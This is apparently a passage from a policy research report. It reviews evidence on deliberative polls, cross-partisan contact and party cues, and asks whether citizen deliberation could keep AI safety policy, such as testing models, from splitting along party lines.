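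Researchers also looked for what changes people's minds. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements from a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges. The event had no control group. Groups in which more speakers supported a proposal moved further toward it. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference. Even people who stayed silent on a proposal moved with their group.

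The finding about examples is consistent with the idea that reasons persuade participants. But a silent listener whose opinion shifts with the group's may have heard a good argument or may just have noticed which way most people were leaning. Keeping the final survey confidential doesn't stop people from noticing this, so social comparison can't be ruled out.

### Who comes, and whether the control group matches

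Not everyone wants to spend a weekend arguing about politics with strangers. NORC can match participants to the country in age, race, education and party, but not in curiosity or patience. Republicans willing to fly to Dallas to discuss immigration with Democrats may therefore be easier to persuade than those who stayed home.

The control group solves only part of this problem. Its members had to fill in questionnaires, while participants had to give up several days. Researchers could account for different starting opinions by comparing how much each group changed, but that comparison doesn't help if one group was more open to persuasion from the start.

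Fishkin and colleagues reply that the groups looked alike at the start in the ways that should matter most. They did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and they gave almost identical answers about people who disagreed with them strongly, including whether such people "have good reasons" for their views. This is reassuring, but the groups did differ on the other two knowledge questions, and people may say their opponents have good reasons without being willing to spend a weekend with them.

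Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll shows what the whole public would think if it had the chance to consider an issue properly. This requires that people who decline to take part would respond to deliberation in the same way as those who accept. The evidence is much stronger for the more modest claim that deliberation narrows party differences among people willing to take part. Anyone organizing discussions about AI safety would also have to work with the people who agree to come.

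Small samples are also a problem when the results are broken down by party. The Philadelphia poll of Pennsylvania voters summarized in *America in One Room* (2025) had 175 participants and 502 controls. If about 70 of the participants were Republicans, each one who changed sides would move the Republican figure by more than a percentage point. Even in the larger polls, the results for the 26 proposals are not independent, since the same people rated all of them after the same weekend.

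### Researchers testing their own method

Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, directs the Stanford laboratory that runs many of them and has helped write much of the research showing that they work. "Deliberative Polling" is a registered trademark, and Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please?*, by a journalist who watched the 2023 event, describes the method as more or less Fishkin's property. Helena, which calls itself a global problem-solving organization, helped organize the three national polls, and its foundation paid for the research in Dallas. People who have spent decades on an idea make many small choices about which questions to ask and which results to put first, and those choices may favor the idea even without any dishonesty.

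Several safeguards limit the damage such choices can do. NORC, rather than Fishkin's team, recruited the participants and the control group. The researchers published the Dallas data, so critics can rerun the analysis, and they reported unfavorable results, including that the shifts on policy had largely faded ten months later. There is still little independent confirmation. Esterling, Fung and Lee provide some, but two members of Goyal's team helped develop the Stanford platform that hosted the discussions the team studied.

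### Movement that favors one party

On 21 of the 26 polarized proposals in Dallas, only one party moderated. On immigration, mainly Republicans moderated, and in the climate poll nearly all the movement was toward policies that Democrats already preferred. The changes that the Stanford laboratory publicized in 2023 were mostly toward making voting easier, which Democrats also tend to favor. A conservative could reasonably suspect that "depolarization" means persuading Republicans to agree with Democrats.

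Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, examined opinion changes in a small set of deliberative polls and found that participants tended to move toward more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. The study left out questions on which opinions had not changed. The clearest shifts were on factual statements rather than values, so part of the movement may have come from what people learned.

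Fishkin and colleagues' best evidence against the charge that the process favors Democrats is what happened on economic policy. Participants in Dallas moved to the left on the other four subjects, but they moved to the right on this one, in one of the largest shifts of the weekend. Support among Democrats for the $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 percent, and for automatically enrolling people in a more generous version of Medicare from 70 to 56 percent. A process rigged for Democrats would probably not have reduced support for two of their most popular proposals. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation can move people in either direction, depending on which issues the organizers choose.

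That answer shifts the suspicion from the discussion to the agenda. If the choice of issues determines which party moves more, whoever chooses them has a good deal of influence over how the result will look. So do the people who prepare the briefing and choose the experts, even when everyone is trying to be fair. But requiring both parties to move equally would also be a bias, because there is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them on every question.

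For AI safety, the appearance of bias could matter as much as actual bias. Republican leaders could easily dismiss a poll in which mostly Republicans changed their minds, particularly after President Trump called warnings about AI a conspiracy. Organizers could reduce this risk by letting skeptics of regulation write their own side of the briefing and choose their own experts. They could also run the poll twice, with a different team preparing the materials each time, to see how much the changes in opinion depend on who prepares them.

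## What contact between opposing partisans changes

The voters who spent a weekend in Dallas went home liking the other party's supporters more, and meeting them may have mattered more than the briefings. Psychologists have studied whether contact between groups has this effect since the 1940s, mostly in research on race, and political scientists have recently tested it on Republicans and Democrats. Contact can make opposing partisans like each other more, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that it changes their views on policy or makes them less likely to follow their party's leaders.

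### Allport's four conditions

After the U.S. Merchant Marine began to desegregate, white seamen who had made more voyages with Black crewmates had more positive racial attitudes. A few years later, researchers compared housing projects in Newark, which put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, with projects in New York that assigned apartments regardless of race. White women in the integrated projects thought better of their Black neighbors than white women in the segregated projects did.

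In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned findings like these into a theory of intergroup contact. He thought the effect depended on the kind of contact. He expected prejudice to fall if the two groups met as equals, had common goals, cooperated to reach them, and had the support of authorities, law or custom. A workplace where all the managers are white and all the laborers are Black has plenty of contact but fails the first condition.

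Pettigrew and Tropp, in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, pooled 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. They found that contact typically reduces prejudice, and that the improvement usually extends beyond the people participants met to the rest of that group. Allport's conditions made the effect larger but were not essential.

Tolerant people may seek out contact in the first place, which weakens this evidence. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this and found larger effects in the more rigorous studies, but only about 5 percent of the studies were experiments. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore counted only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. It found 27, none of them about political parties.

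On average, contact in those experiments reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are, so researchers can use it to compare results from different scales. But the larger experiments found smaller effects, a sign that small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. In one of the better experiments, Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer classes together for 16 weeks, but their prejudice did not change. Paluck and colleagues concluded that nobody had systematically tested Allport's conditions.

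Lowe (2024), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, analyzed 34 experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their main outcomes in advance, which reduces the risk of selective reporting. The average effect of contact was only about 0.05 standard deviations, or little more than 1 degree on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Most of the experiments met most or all of Allport's conditions, so poor conditions don't explain the small effect. Contact improved attitudes and behavior more toward the people participants had met than toward the group as a whole.

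These averages come mostly from studies of contact across race, religion and nationality. People choose their party, and many know the other side mainly from the news, so a short meeting could teach them more. Experiments on partisans have found larger effects than Lowe's average.

### Twelve minutes with a stranger

*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports experiments that paired Republicans with Democrats for video calls. In the first, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about what a perfect day would look like. The researchers told only some of the pairs that they supported different parties, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of knowing that the other person supports the opposing party.

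People who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than people who did not, and were more likely to think that those voters respected their own party's voters. The 9-degree difference is about half the growth in affective polarization that Iyengar and colleagues reported for 1978 to 2016. Both effects had disappeared in a follow-up survey about three months later.

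The conversations also had no clear effect on nine political outcomes, even immediately afterward. Participants did not move toward the other party's policy views or become more supportive of bipartisan cooperation in Congress. They were no less willing to vote for a candidate of their own party who had violated democratic norms. They also did not feel reliably warmer toward the other party's politicians. Santoro and Broockman think this last result may explain the others, because kinder feelings toward voters would probably have to extend to leaders before they affected people's political choices.

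The second experiment, with 338 people recruited through Facebook advertisements, tested whether the subject of the conversation mattered. The table shows the effect of each conversation on warmth toward the other party's voters.

| Subject of conversation | Told partner's party? | Median length | Effect on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect day | No | 13.4 minutes | Comparison group |
| A perfect day | Yes | 13.6 minutes | 0.41 standard deviations |
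| What each person likes about their own party | Yes | 13.7 minutes | Not significant |
| What each person dislikes about the other party | Yes | 17.9 minutes | 0.15 standard deviations, not significant |

The perfect-day conversation again made people warmer, and significantly more so than the two political conversations. People who talked about their own party's strengths felt less listened to than the comparison group. The conversations in which people criticized the other party lasted longest, and afterward participants put more value on talking across party lines. In the recordings, people often agreed with a partner's criticism of their own party. These participants may also have become more moderate on policy, but that result could easily be due to chance.

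The experiment had fewer than 100 people in a typical group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the political conversations. It also doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats should avoid discussing policy, because Santoro and Broockman had participants discuss the parties themselves. They chose that subject because Republicans and Democrats often turn out to agree on individual issues. Braver Angels, which encourages partisans to discuss their disagreements, might also get better results than the experiment did with strangers who received almost no instructions.

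### When talking about politics helps

In *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, Rossiter and Carlson (2022) chose an especially difficult subject and moment. Immediately after Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021, they asked Republicans and Democrats to discuss the 2020 election online for eight minutes. A comparison group wrote a short essay on the election alone. The experiment had 578 participants. Among the Republicans, 85 percent said they felt more like losers than winners in politics.

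The conversations raised participants' warmth toward the other party's supporters by 6.2 points, and the effect was still 4.5 points three days later. It did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. But the conversations did not change participants' trust in how the election had been run or their support for democratic values.

The apparent conflict with Santoro and Broockman's result for political conversations may come from the experiments' different comparison groups. Rossiter and Carlson's comparison group talked to nobody, so their effect includes any benefit of simply having a conversation. Santoro and Broockman's comparison group also had a pleasant conversation, which is harder to improve on.

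In *We Need to Talk* (2021), Levendusky and Stecula tested conversations that started from agreement. Groups of Republicans and Democrats read and discussed an article about how much the parties' supporters have in common, while other groups read something nonpolitical. According to Santoro and Broockman, feelings toward the other party improved and the improvement lasted at least a week, although the design can't separate the effect of the article from that of the conversation. Levendusky and Stecula explained in The Fulcrum that many people get their picture of the other party from media that amplify its most extreme voices. Meeting its ordinary supporters can correct that picture.

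If so, an opponent who agrees should have more effect than one who disagrees, as people expect opponents to. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested this with an AI chatbot because they could give it any combination of party and opinion. Each of 1,983 participants wrote down a view on a political issue. The chatbot then played a Republican or a Democrat who either agreed or disagreed with that view.

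Talking with an opponent who agreed raised participants' warmth toward the other party by 4.3 points, compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed. It also reduced the distance they saw between their own view and the other party's by 11.3 points. Talking with an opponent who disagreed had a smaller effect on warmth, and that effect disappeared among participants who had correctly understood the position of the chatbot they talked to. Participants' own views on the issue did not change.

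At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had faded. The exception was that people who had talked with a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view than the comparison group did.

### Small effects that fade

In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies, covering many ways of reducing partisan dislike. The average treatment reduced it by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks.

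Holliday and colleagues tried using more than one treatment in two large experiments. Combining several treatments in one sitting did not make the reduction in polarization substantially larger or longer-lasting, and neither did repeating them over time. The researchers concluded that treatments aimed at individuals are useful for studying polarization but will not reduce it across society on their own, and that lasting change will probably require changing how political leaders behave and the incentives that reward them for conflict. Their experiments do not rule out a lasting effect from years of working or living alongside political opponents.

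Conversation compares reasonably well with that average. The perfect-day call produced a 9-degree change, the election conversation 6.2, and the weekend in Dallas 13 or 14. But these figures come from different samples with different comparison groups, so they can't establish that conversation is the best method.

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, 2024) tested 25 short online treatments at once to compare them more fairly. The treatments were chosen from 252 proposals by researchers and activists and randomly assigned among 32,059 Republicans and Democrats. All but two reduced dislike of the other party, by as much as 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and only five reduced support for political violence.

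The treatment that reduced dislike most was a video of contact between other people. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes it as a brewery's commercial, just over four minutes long, in which pairs of strangers build a bar together before learning that they strongly disagree about politics. Each pair then chooses to stay and discuss the disagreement over a beer. The strangers cooperate as equals on a shared task, much as Allport recommended, and get along before the disagreement comes up. But the video is an advertiser's version of events, in which everyone stays.

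### Liking opponents and agreeing with them

Suppose a Republican who supports testing AI models has a friendly conversation with a Democratic neighbor. She may think better of Democrats afterward and still hold the same view on testing. A month later, she may drop that view because President Trump calls testing a plot. In that case, the conversation reduced affective polarization but did not change issue polarization or her responsiveness to elite cues.

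Several experiments suggest that people's feelings toward opponents and their policy views are separate. The perfect-day conversations and the agreeing opponent in Kim and colleagues' experiment both increased warmth without changing policy views. Conversely, Argyle (2025) found that persuasive messages from AI moderated some people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they thought opponents should be treated.

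One reason may be that contact works mainly through emotion. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 500 effects in which contact reduced prejudice more by easing anxiety and increasing empathy than by adding knowledge. Feeling less anxious around Democrats gives a Republican no new reason to support or oppose a safety rule. A deliberative poll also gives participants arguments, so its effects on policy views don't show that contact alone would change those views.

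Some evidence points the other way. In the megastudy, treatments that reduced dislike also tended to reduce opposition to bipartisan cooperation and bias in how people judged politically charged facts. Voelkel and colleagues had far more participants than Santoro and Broockman, so they could detect changes that the smaller study might have missed. But a treatment can affect two attitudes separately, so the pattern does not prove that less dislike led to fairer judgment. In Britain, researchers brought together people who had voted to leave the European Union and people who had voted to remain. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* reports that participants became more willing to compromise, but it reports no significant long-term effects.

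Voelkel and colleagues also cite research linking partisan dislike to a weak collective response to COVID-19. The pandemic is a useful comparison because neither party had a position on it at first. People who strongly disliked the other party may have been quicker to adopt their own party's line. But they probably also follow politics most closely, so they would have heard that line sooner whatever they felt about the other party.

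None of this shows that contact makes people less likely to follow their leaders. Santoro and Broockman came closest to testing that. They asked whether participants put agreement on issues ahead of party when choosing a candidate, and the conversations made no difference. Their result for politicians is also discouraging. Someone who has warmed to Democratic voters but not Democratic politicians could still turn against a cause because those politicians champion it, as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans did on climate change.

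### An issue on which voters still mostly agree

Republican and Democratic voters already give similar answers about testing AI models and keeping them under human control, so contact has little disagreement to reduce. It could help by making people slower to split along party lines when their leaders do, but that effect is untested. To matter in the 2028 presidential campaign, the effect would also have to last much longer than the warmer feelings that contact produces, which fade within weeks or months.

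The people most likely to divide along party lines are also hard to reach. Most partisans avoid talking with the other side, and the British researchers found it especially hard to arrange meetings for people with more extreme views of their opponents. Santoro and Broockman's participants had all volunteered for a video call with a stranger.

AI safety has an advantage as a subject for such conversations. As long as voters mostly agree on it, a Republican and a Democrat who discuss it will often find that they want the same safeguards, and unexpected agreement seems to improve partisans' feelings toward each other most. But the agreement won't be unexpected to someone who has never thought about where the other party stands on AI, because they have no false belief to correct. For now, discussing AI safety may improve relations between the parties more than the improved relations would help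 AI safety.

The only effect that lasted a month in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from disagreement within a party. This was one result among many, and participants were talking to a chatbot. But it suggests that organizers should let participants hear members of their own party disagree about AI, as well as members of the other party agree. A Republican who has heard other Republicans argue for and against federal testing may be less likely to assume that either view is the party's position.

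## Whether deliberation can protect an issue before the parties divide on it

Deliberative polls have mainly shown that discussion can narrow existing divisions between the parties. Republican and Democratic voters already mostly agree on testing AI models, so there is very little division to narrow.

Deliberation can protect that agreement only if it makes people keep their view when leaders of their own party later oppose it. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, and evidence that deliberation narrows an existing gap between the parties is weak support for it. *Deliberative Distortions* describes deliberation as undoing the outside world's effects on people's attitudes. If party leaders have not yet had much effect on what voters think about testing, deliberation has little to undo. Afterward, participants return to what Fishkin and colleagues call a "largely non-deliberative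 society," where they will hear from those leaders.

Deliberation may still offer some protection, because someone who has studied a proposal for a weekend has less need to borrow an opinion from a party and has already heard the main arguments against it. But a party cue also gives voters information. When a Republican senator opposes a testing rule, a Republican voter learns that someone with similar values has found a problem with it.

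### Conversation after a one-sided message

The political scientist James Druckman and his co-authors have run several experiments on what limits the influence of political leaders. *Framing and Deliberation* (Druckman and Nelson, 2003) studied framing, the practice of emphasizing one aspect of an issue so that people judge the whole issue by it. A few hundred participants read one of two versions of an article about campaign finance reform. One emphasized free speech, which reform might restrict, and the other emphasized the power of special interests, which reform might reduce. Some participants then discussed the subject in small groups, while others gave their opinions without discussion.

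The article's emphasis affected the opinions of people who had no discussion and of people whose whole group had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that combined readers of both versions. Discussion therefore protected people from a one-sided message only when they heard from someone who had read the other side.

Inviting equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats can bring both sides of a divisive subject such as immigration into the room, but on AI testing, such a group might consist almost entirely of people who favor it. The group would then resemble the ones in which everyone had read the same article, and organizers would have to supply the opposing case themselves, through the briefing and the experts.

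The experiment doesn't directly test whether deliberation protects people against later party cues. Participants read the article first and talked afterward, so the conversation corrected an influence that had just occurred. To test protection, the discussion would have to come first and the one-sided message weeks later. The articles also didn't tell readers where their party stood. When Druckman and Nelson surveyed participants again about ten days later, the effects of the articles had faded anyway, whereas a party's leaders can repeat a message for years.

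### When the parties take opposite sides

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) compared how strongly arguments and party cues influence opinion. The researchers gave more than a thousand Americans arguments for and against two proposals, one on drilling for oil and gas offshore and the other on legal status for immigrants who had arrived as children. They had checked beforehand which arguments people found strong or weak. Some participants read only the arguments, some also read which party supported the proposal, and some read both which party supported it and that the parties were far apart on it.

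When participants read that the parties were not far apart, they sided with the stronger argument, even if their own party was on the other side. When they read that the parties were polarized, they followed their party whether its argument was strong or weak, and they became more confident in their opinions. If this result carries over to AI, good arguments would help most before the parties divide and much less afterward.

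Newer evidence is more encouraging about the power of arguments, but not about the influence of party leaders. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions often moved opinion more than the messages did. But the messages were about as persuasive when participants knew their leader disagreed as when they didn't, which suggests that people add the two influences together.

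If the effects of arguments and party cues simply add up, deliberation could preserve support for a proposal without preventing a party gap. Suppose 65 percent of each party supports testing AI models, and discussion raises the figure to 75 percent. The parties' leaders then take opposite sides, which lowers support by 15 points among Republicans and raises it by 5 among Democrats. Support ends up at 60 percent among Republicans and 80 percent among Democrats, compared with 50 and 70 percent had there been no discussion. The gap is 20 points in both cases, but after the discussion a clear majority of Republicans still supports testing. This benefit depends on the discussion raising support, which organizers of a neutral event cannot promise.

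Survey experiments measure reactions to a few sentences on a screen. Evidence from real changes of party position is rare because, according to *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), parties seldom change position on major issues, and when they do, researchers usually arrive too late to measure the effect. The paper's evidence comes from Denmark, where a party reversed its position on two welfare benefits while a survey was following the same voters over time. The party's supporters changed their opinions quickly and substantially, even when this went against what they had believed before. These voters had not deliberated, so the case can't show whether deliberation would have helped. But they followed their party despite having a direct personal interest in the benefits, which is more than most people have in AI testing.

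### Warning people in advance

In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested a form of protection closer to what AI safety would need. They ran survey experiments with national samples on two energy technologies, hydraulic fracturing and carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes are tiny structures with possible uses in solar power, and hardly anyone had an opinion on them. Telling people about a scientific consensus in favor of a technology increased support for it. Adding a message that politics colors scientific work and makes it hard to know what to believe canceled that increase.

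The researchers then tried two remedies, and both helped. Some participants read a warning to dismiss politicizing claims before they saw the message, while others read a correction after it. *Chapter 5 Misinformation Prevention and Response*, a guide from the Kansas health department (KDHE), cites the experiments in advising that corrections and warnings both work but that prevention is key.

The warnings came before the message they were meant to counter, as protection requires, but only moments before. Inoculating someone in the spring against what a president says in the fall is much harder. The politicizing message was also a general doubt about science rather than a statement from a leader the participants trusted. Finally, the method depended on having a scientific consensus for participants to rely on. Researchers disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, so a deliberative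 poll that warned participants to dismiss doubts about that risk would take one side of a real dispute and would no longer be neutral.

Organizers could instead tell participants how parties come to hold their positions. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed a party's endorsement significantly less if they also read that the party had adopted its position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. A briefing on AI could describe the Leading the Future and Public First networks, which have each spent millions on candidates in both parties. It would be fair only if it covered both networks, and it might then weaken party cues in favor of testing as much as cues against it. People in the experiments read about the lobbying alongside the endorsement, whereas people who learned about it in a briefing might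 not remember it when they heard from a party leader weeks later.

### A citizens' panel against a party leader

Most voters will never attend a deliberative event, but they can read its conclusions. The best-studied example is the Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon established in 2009. A panel of about 20 voters spends four or five days studying a ballot measure, hears from supporters, opponents and neutral experts, and writes a one-page statement. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

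*Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) tested statements from three such panels before the November 2018 election. The study randomly assigned 1,561 people in Oregon, Massachusetts and California to read the official voter pamphlet, the panel's statement or, in some cases, both. The table compares people who read only the pamphlet with people who read the statement. In Oregon and Massachusetts, the second group also read the pamphlet.

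| Ballot measure | Panel members' own votes | Pamphlet only | With the panel's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable housing bond, Portland area | 8 for, 12 against | 54% for, 27% against | 36% for, 49% against |
| Rent control, California | 12 for, 8 against | 28% for, 40% against | 33% for, 34% against |
| Hospital staffing levels, Massachusetts | 7 for, 10 against | No percentages reported | No significant change |

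In Oregon, the statement turned a majority in favor into a plurality against, although each group had only about 70 people. The California result was just short of statistical significance. Only the Massachusetts statement made people better informed, but it didn't change how they planned to vote. The housing bond passed with 59 percent of the vote, so any effect the statement had on its readers did not decide the outcome.

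*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments from 2010 to 2018, with 10,872 respondents, on how voters respond to statements from panels of ordinary citizens. It cites an earlier analysis of these surveys in which Republicans and Democrats gained about the same amount of knowledge. This is good evidence that such panels can inform voters across party lines.

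But respondents in these experiments did not see a party leader attack the panel's conclusions, so we can't tell from them whether the leader or the panel would have more influence. Many of the measures were also local or technical, and some respondents may not have known where their party stood. A party leader who wanted to discredit a panel could appeal to existing distrust. Már and Gastil asked people how much they would trust minipublics in various roles, and between 33 and 42 percent were unsure on each question. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did, and that gap was the largest between any of the groups compared.

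Telling people how fair the process was may not increase their trust. Már and Gastil varied the description of the California panel, telling some readers that its members were randomly selected, had met for four days or had consulted independent experts, but none of these details increased trust. Hearing that the panel had met with advocates and opponents of the measure slightly reduced trust, and the drop was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats. The difference between the parties was not itself significant, and Már and Gastil warn against reading much into it, because California has nearly twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. The statements influenced people who distrusted minipublics about as much as people who trusted them, though the earlier analysis of the Oregon-style reviews found that trust mattered somewhat.

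People may also respond to a panel's verdict without learning its reasons. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports five studies in which participants learned only how a deliberative event had changed the opinions of the citizens who attended. The participants' own opinions also shifted on several policies. In *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, Boulianne (2017) reports two telephone experiments with 400 people each, in which hearing about a minipublic increased support for some policies and made no difference to others. A verdict that influences people this way is a cue that could compete with a party leader's, but people who know only the verdict lack the arguments that might help them resist the leader's cue.

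### The risk of starting the fight

Deliberation could also hasten the division it is meant to prevent. Voters may agree about AI testing partly because few of them have thought about it as a political issue. A well-publicized national discussion would bring it to their attention and prompt them to ask where people like them stand. It would also show politicians that they could compete for votes on the issue. Ársælsson and Gastil themselves write that questions about AI "will likely become politicized once they appear in policy agendas."

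This worry has some support, because the divisions over Kyoto and the HPV vaccine both followed bursts of publicity. But in both cases, the publicity came with a politician or company campaigning for one side. A balanced discussion with sponsors from both parties would be different, though that difference could disappear if a party leader described it as the other side's project.

*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that when people read news reports that the public is deeply divided, they moderate their own positions in reaction but dislike the other party more. A story headlined "Republicans and Democrats clash over AI" might therefore worsen the two groups' feelings about each other more than it divides them over testing. But that research concerns reports of a divided public, and a report that Trump opposes a rule gives his supporters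 a clearer signal to follow.

Organizers can't easily avoid this risk by keeping quiet, because a discussion that nobody hears about protects only the people who took part. The case for silence has also weakened since the summer, because more voters now see AI as a priority and Trump has already told them what he thinks of the warnings. A discussion among a few hundred people would add little to that. Leaders have begun to take sides on slowing AI development, so staying quiet about it would mostly mean that voters hear only from those leaders. The case for silence is stronger for a narrow audit rule that few voters have heard of, and members of Congress might do better to negotiate the details before anyone organizes a public event.

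### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether deliberation protects an issue by randomly assigning some people to discuss an AI proposal that the parties don't yet divide on, then showing all participants, several weeks later, messages in which the parties take opposing sides. Government review of powerful models before release would suit this test, since Republicans and Democrats were only 2 points apart on it in the AI Policy Institute's June poll.

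All participants should first agree to attend a weekend discussion, whatever its subject. Half would discuss the AI proposal in mixed-party groups, with a balanced briefing and opposing experts. The other half would discuss something unrelated, such as housing. Both halves would meet supporters of the other party and would be equally willing to give up a weekend, so neither friendly contact nor the kind of person who volunteers could explain a difference between them.

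About six weeks later, everyone would answer a survey on AI. A week after that, they would read statements from a prominent Republican opposing the proposal and a prominent Democrat supporting it. They would rate the proposal again immediately and a month later, to check whether the cues' effect had faded. The main result would be how much the party gap grew in each half.

Suppose the cues widened the gap from 2 points to 22 among people who had discussed housing. A gap of 12 points among those who had discussed AI would mean that deliberation had prevented half of the widening, and a gap of 22 would mean it had prevented none. A gap of 32 would support the worry that discussion helps people work out which side their party should be on. The researchers should also report support within each party, because deliberation might preserve majority support among Republicans without reducing the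 gap.

Such an experiment would need roughly 3,100 people, about 780 from each party in each half, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps. This assumes a yes-or-no question on which opinion is close to evenly split. A study the size of the Dallas event, including its control group, could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Online discussions moderated by software make a sample of 3,100 feasible, and one of the polls that Goyal and colleagues analyzed had more than 6,000 participants.

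Showing the cues to everyone keeps the number of participants manageable. Adding a group that saw no cues would isolate the effect of the cues better, but it would take about four times as many participants to reach the same precision. The survey a week earlier serves much of the same purpose, since it would show whether the parties had already moved apart before participants read anything. Extra money would be better spent on a third group that only read the briefing, because if reading alone protected people just as well, the discussions would be unnecessary.

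The cues are the hardest part to get right. Invented statements would deceive participants and might create a real division. Real statements from Trump would be the most powerful, but most participants would already have heard his views. Real statements from senators on a specific bill are probably the best compromise. But because these cues are weaker, any protection from deliberation would look stronger than it would be against a president's statements.

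This design would not test whether publicity about a deliberative event leads politicians to fight over its subject. Researchers could advertise the results in randomly chosen counties, as Larsen and colleagues did with Trump's vaccine endorsement, and compare the party gaps there with those elsewhere. That would measure how voters respond to the publicity, but not how national leaders do, because leaders can't be assigned to counties. The first surveys would also have to begin soon, before the 2028 presidential candidates announce their positions on testing and the parties divide.

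## What happened when citizens deliberated about AI

Thousands of people have taken part in organized deliberations about AI since 2023. Most of them discussed chatbots, social media or software that screens job applicants, and very few discussed the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Organizers have published few results broken down by party, so there is little direct evidence that discussion brings Republicans and Democrats closer on AI.

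### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The deliberative poll most closely tied to current legislation took place in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national sample of 202 people and a Colorado sample of 52, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's consumer AI law. The law covers software that makes predictions or decisions about people, such as who gets a job, an apartment or medical care, but not systems that generate text or images. Participants also considered how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that build such software and the companies that use it.

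The lab's summary lists the samples and topics, but the changes in opinion are in a separate final report. Any breakdown by party would be imprecise. If the national sample included 70 Republicans and 70 Democrats, the margin of error for the gap between the parties would be about 17 percentage points on an evenly split question. Comparing the same people's answers before and after deliberation would be more precise. The Colorado sample is too small to divide by party at all.

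Colorado was still arguing about the law while people deliberated on it. Government Technology reports that the legislature passed it in 2024 and later delayed enforcement from February to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, after months of tension between consumer advocates and the technology industry, a state working group agreed unanimously on how to revise it, according to StateScoop. The working group had to settle on a single package, including who is responsible when something goes wrong, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can support every protection they like without deciding which to give up.

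The Colorado poll is weak evidence about AI safety in any case, because bias in hiring and housing is part of an older political dispute over discrimination. Supporters of the 2019 Idaho bill ran into that dispute and had to drop the bill's requirement that software be free of bias. Republicans and Democrats could disagree about the Colorado law and still agree on testing AI models for catastrophic risks.

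### Chatbots, AI agents and first-time voters

Meta's forum focused more on the company's own products. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. The American sample had 393 participants and 238 controls. Participants considered 38 proposals, including whether a chatbot should tell users it is a bot and whether people should be able to use one for a romantic relationship. The process followed the usual format of a deliberative poll, except that people met by video and software moderated the groups.

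The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. The report compares participants by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by party. Gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed. The share of Americans who had tried a chatbot also rose by almost 12 points between the two surveys, so some people may have changed their minds because they tried the technology rather than because of the discussion.

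Chang and colleagues describe the results as "generalizable to the general population of each country," which is too strong. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 American members of its volunteer panel. A third were interested in taking part, and about 41 percent of those it then invited completed the process. At those rates, about one in seven interviewees would have completed the process if YouGov had invited everyone who was interested. Weighting can't correct for that kind of self-selection.

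The Stanford lab has since run similar events with other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its partners included Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, and its 503 participants came from the United States and India. They favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. Another forum with Meta, on wearable AI devices, had 300 American and 250 Indian participants, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Neither announcement gives results by party.

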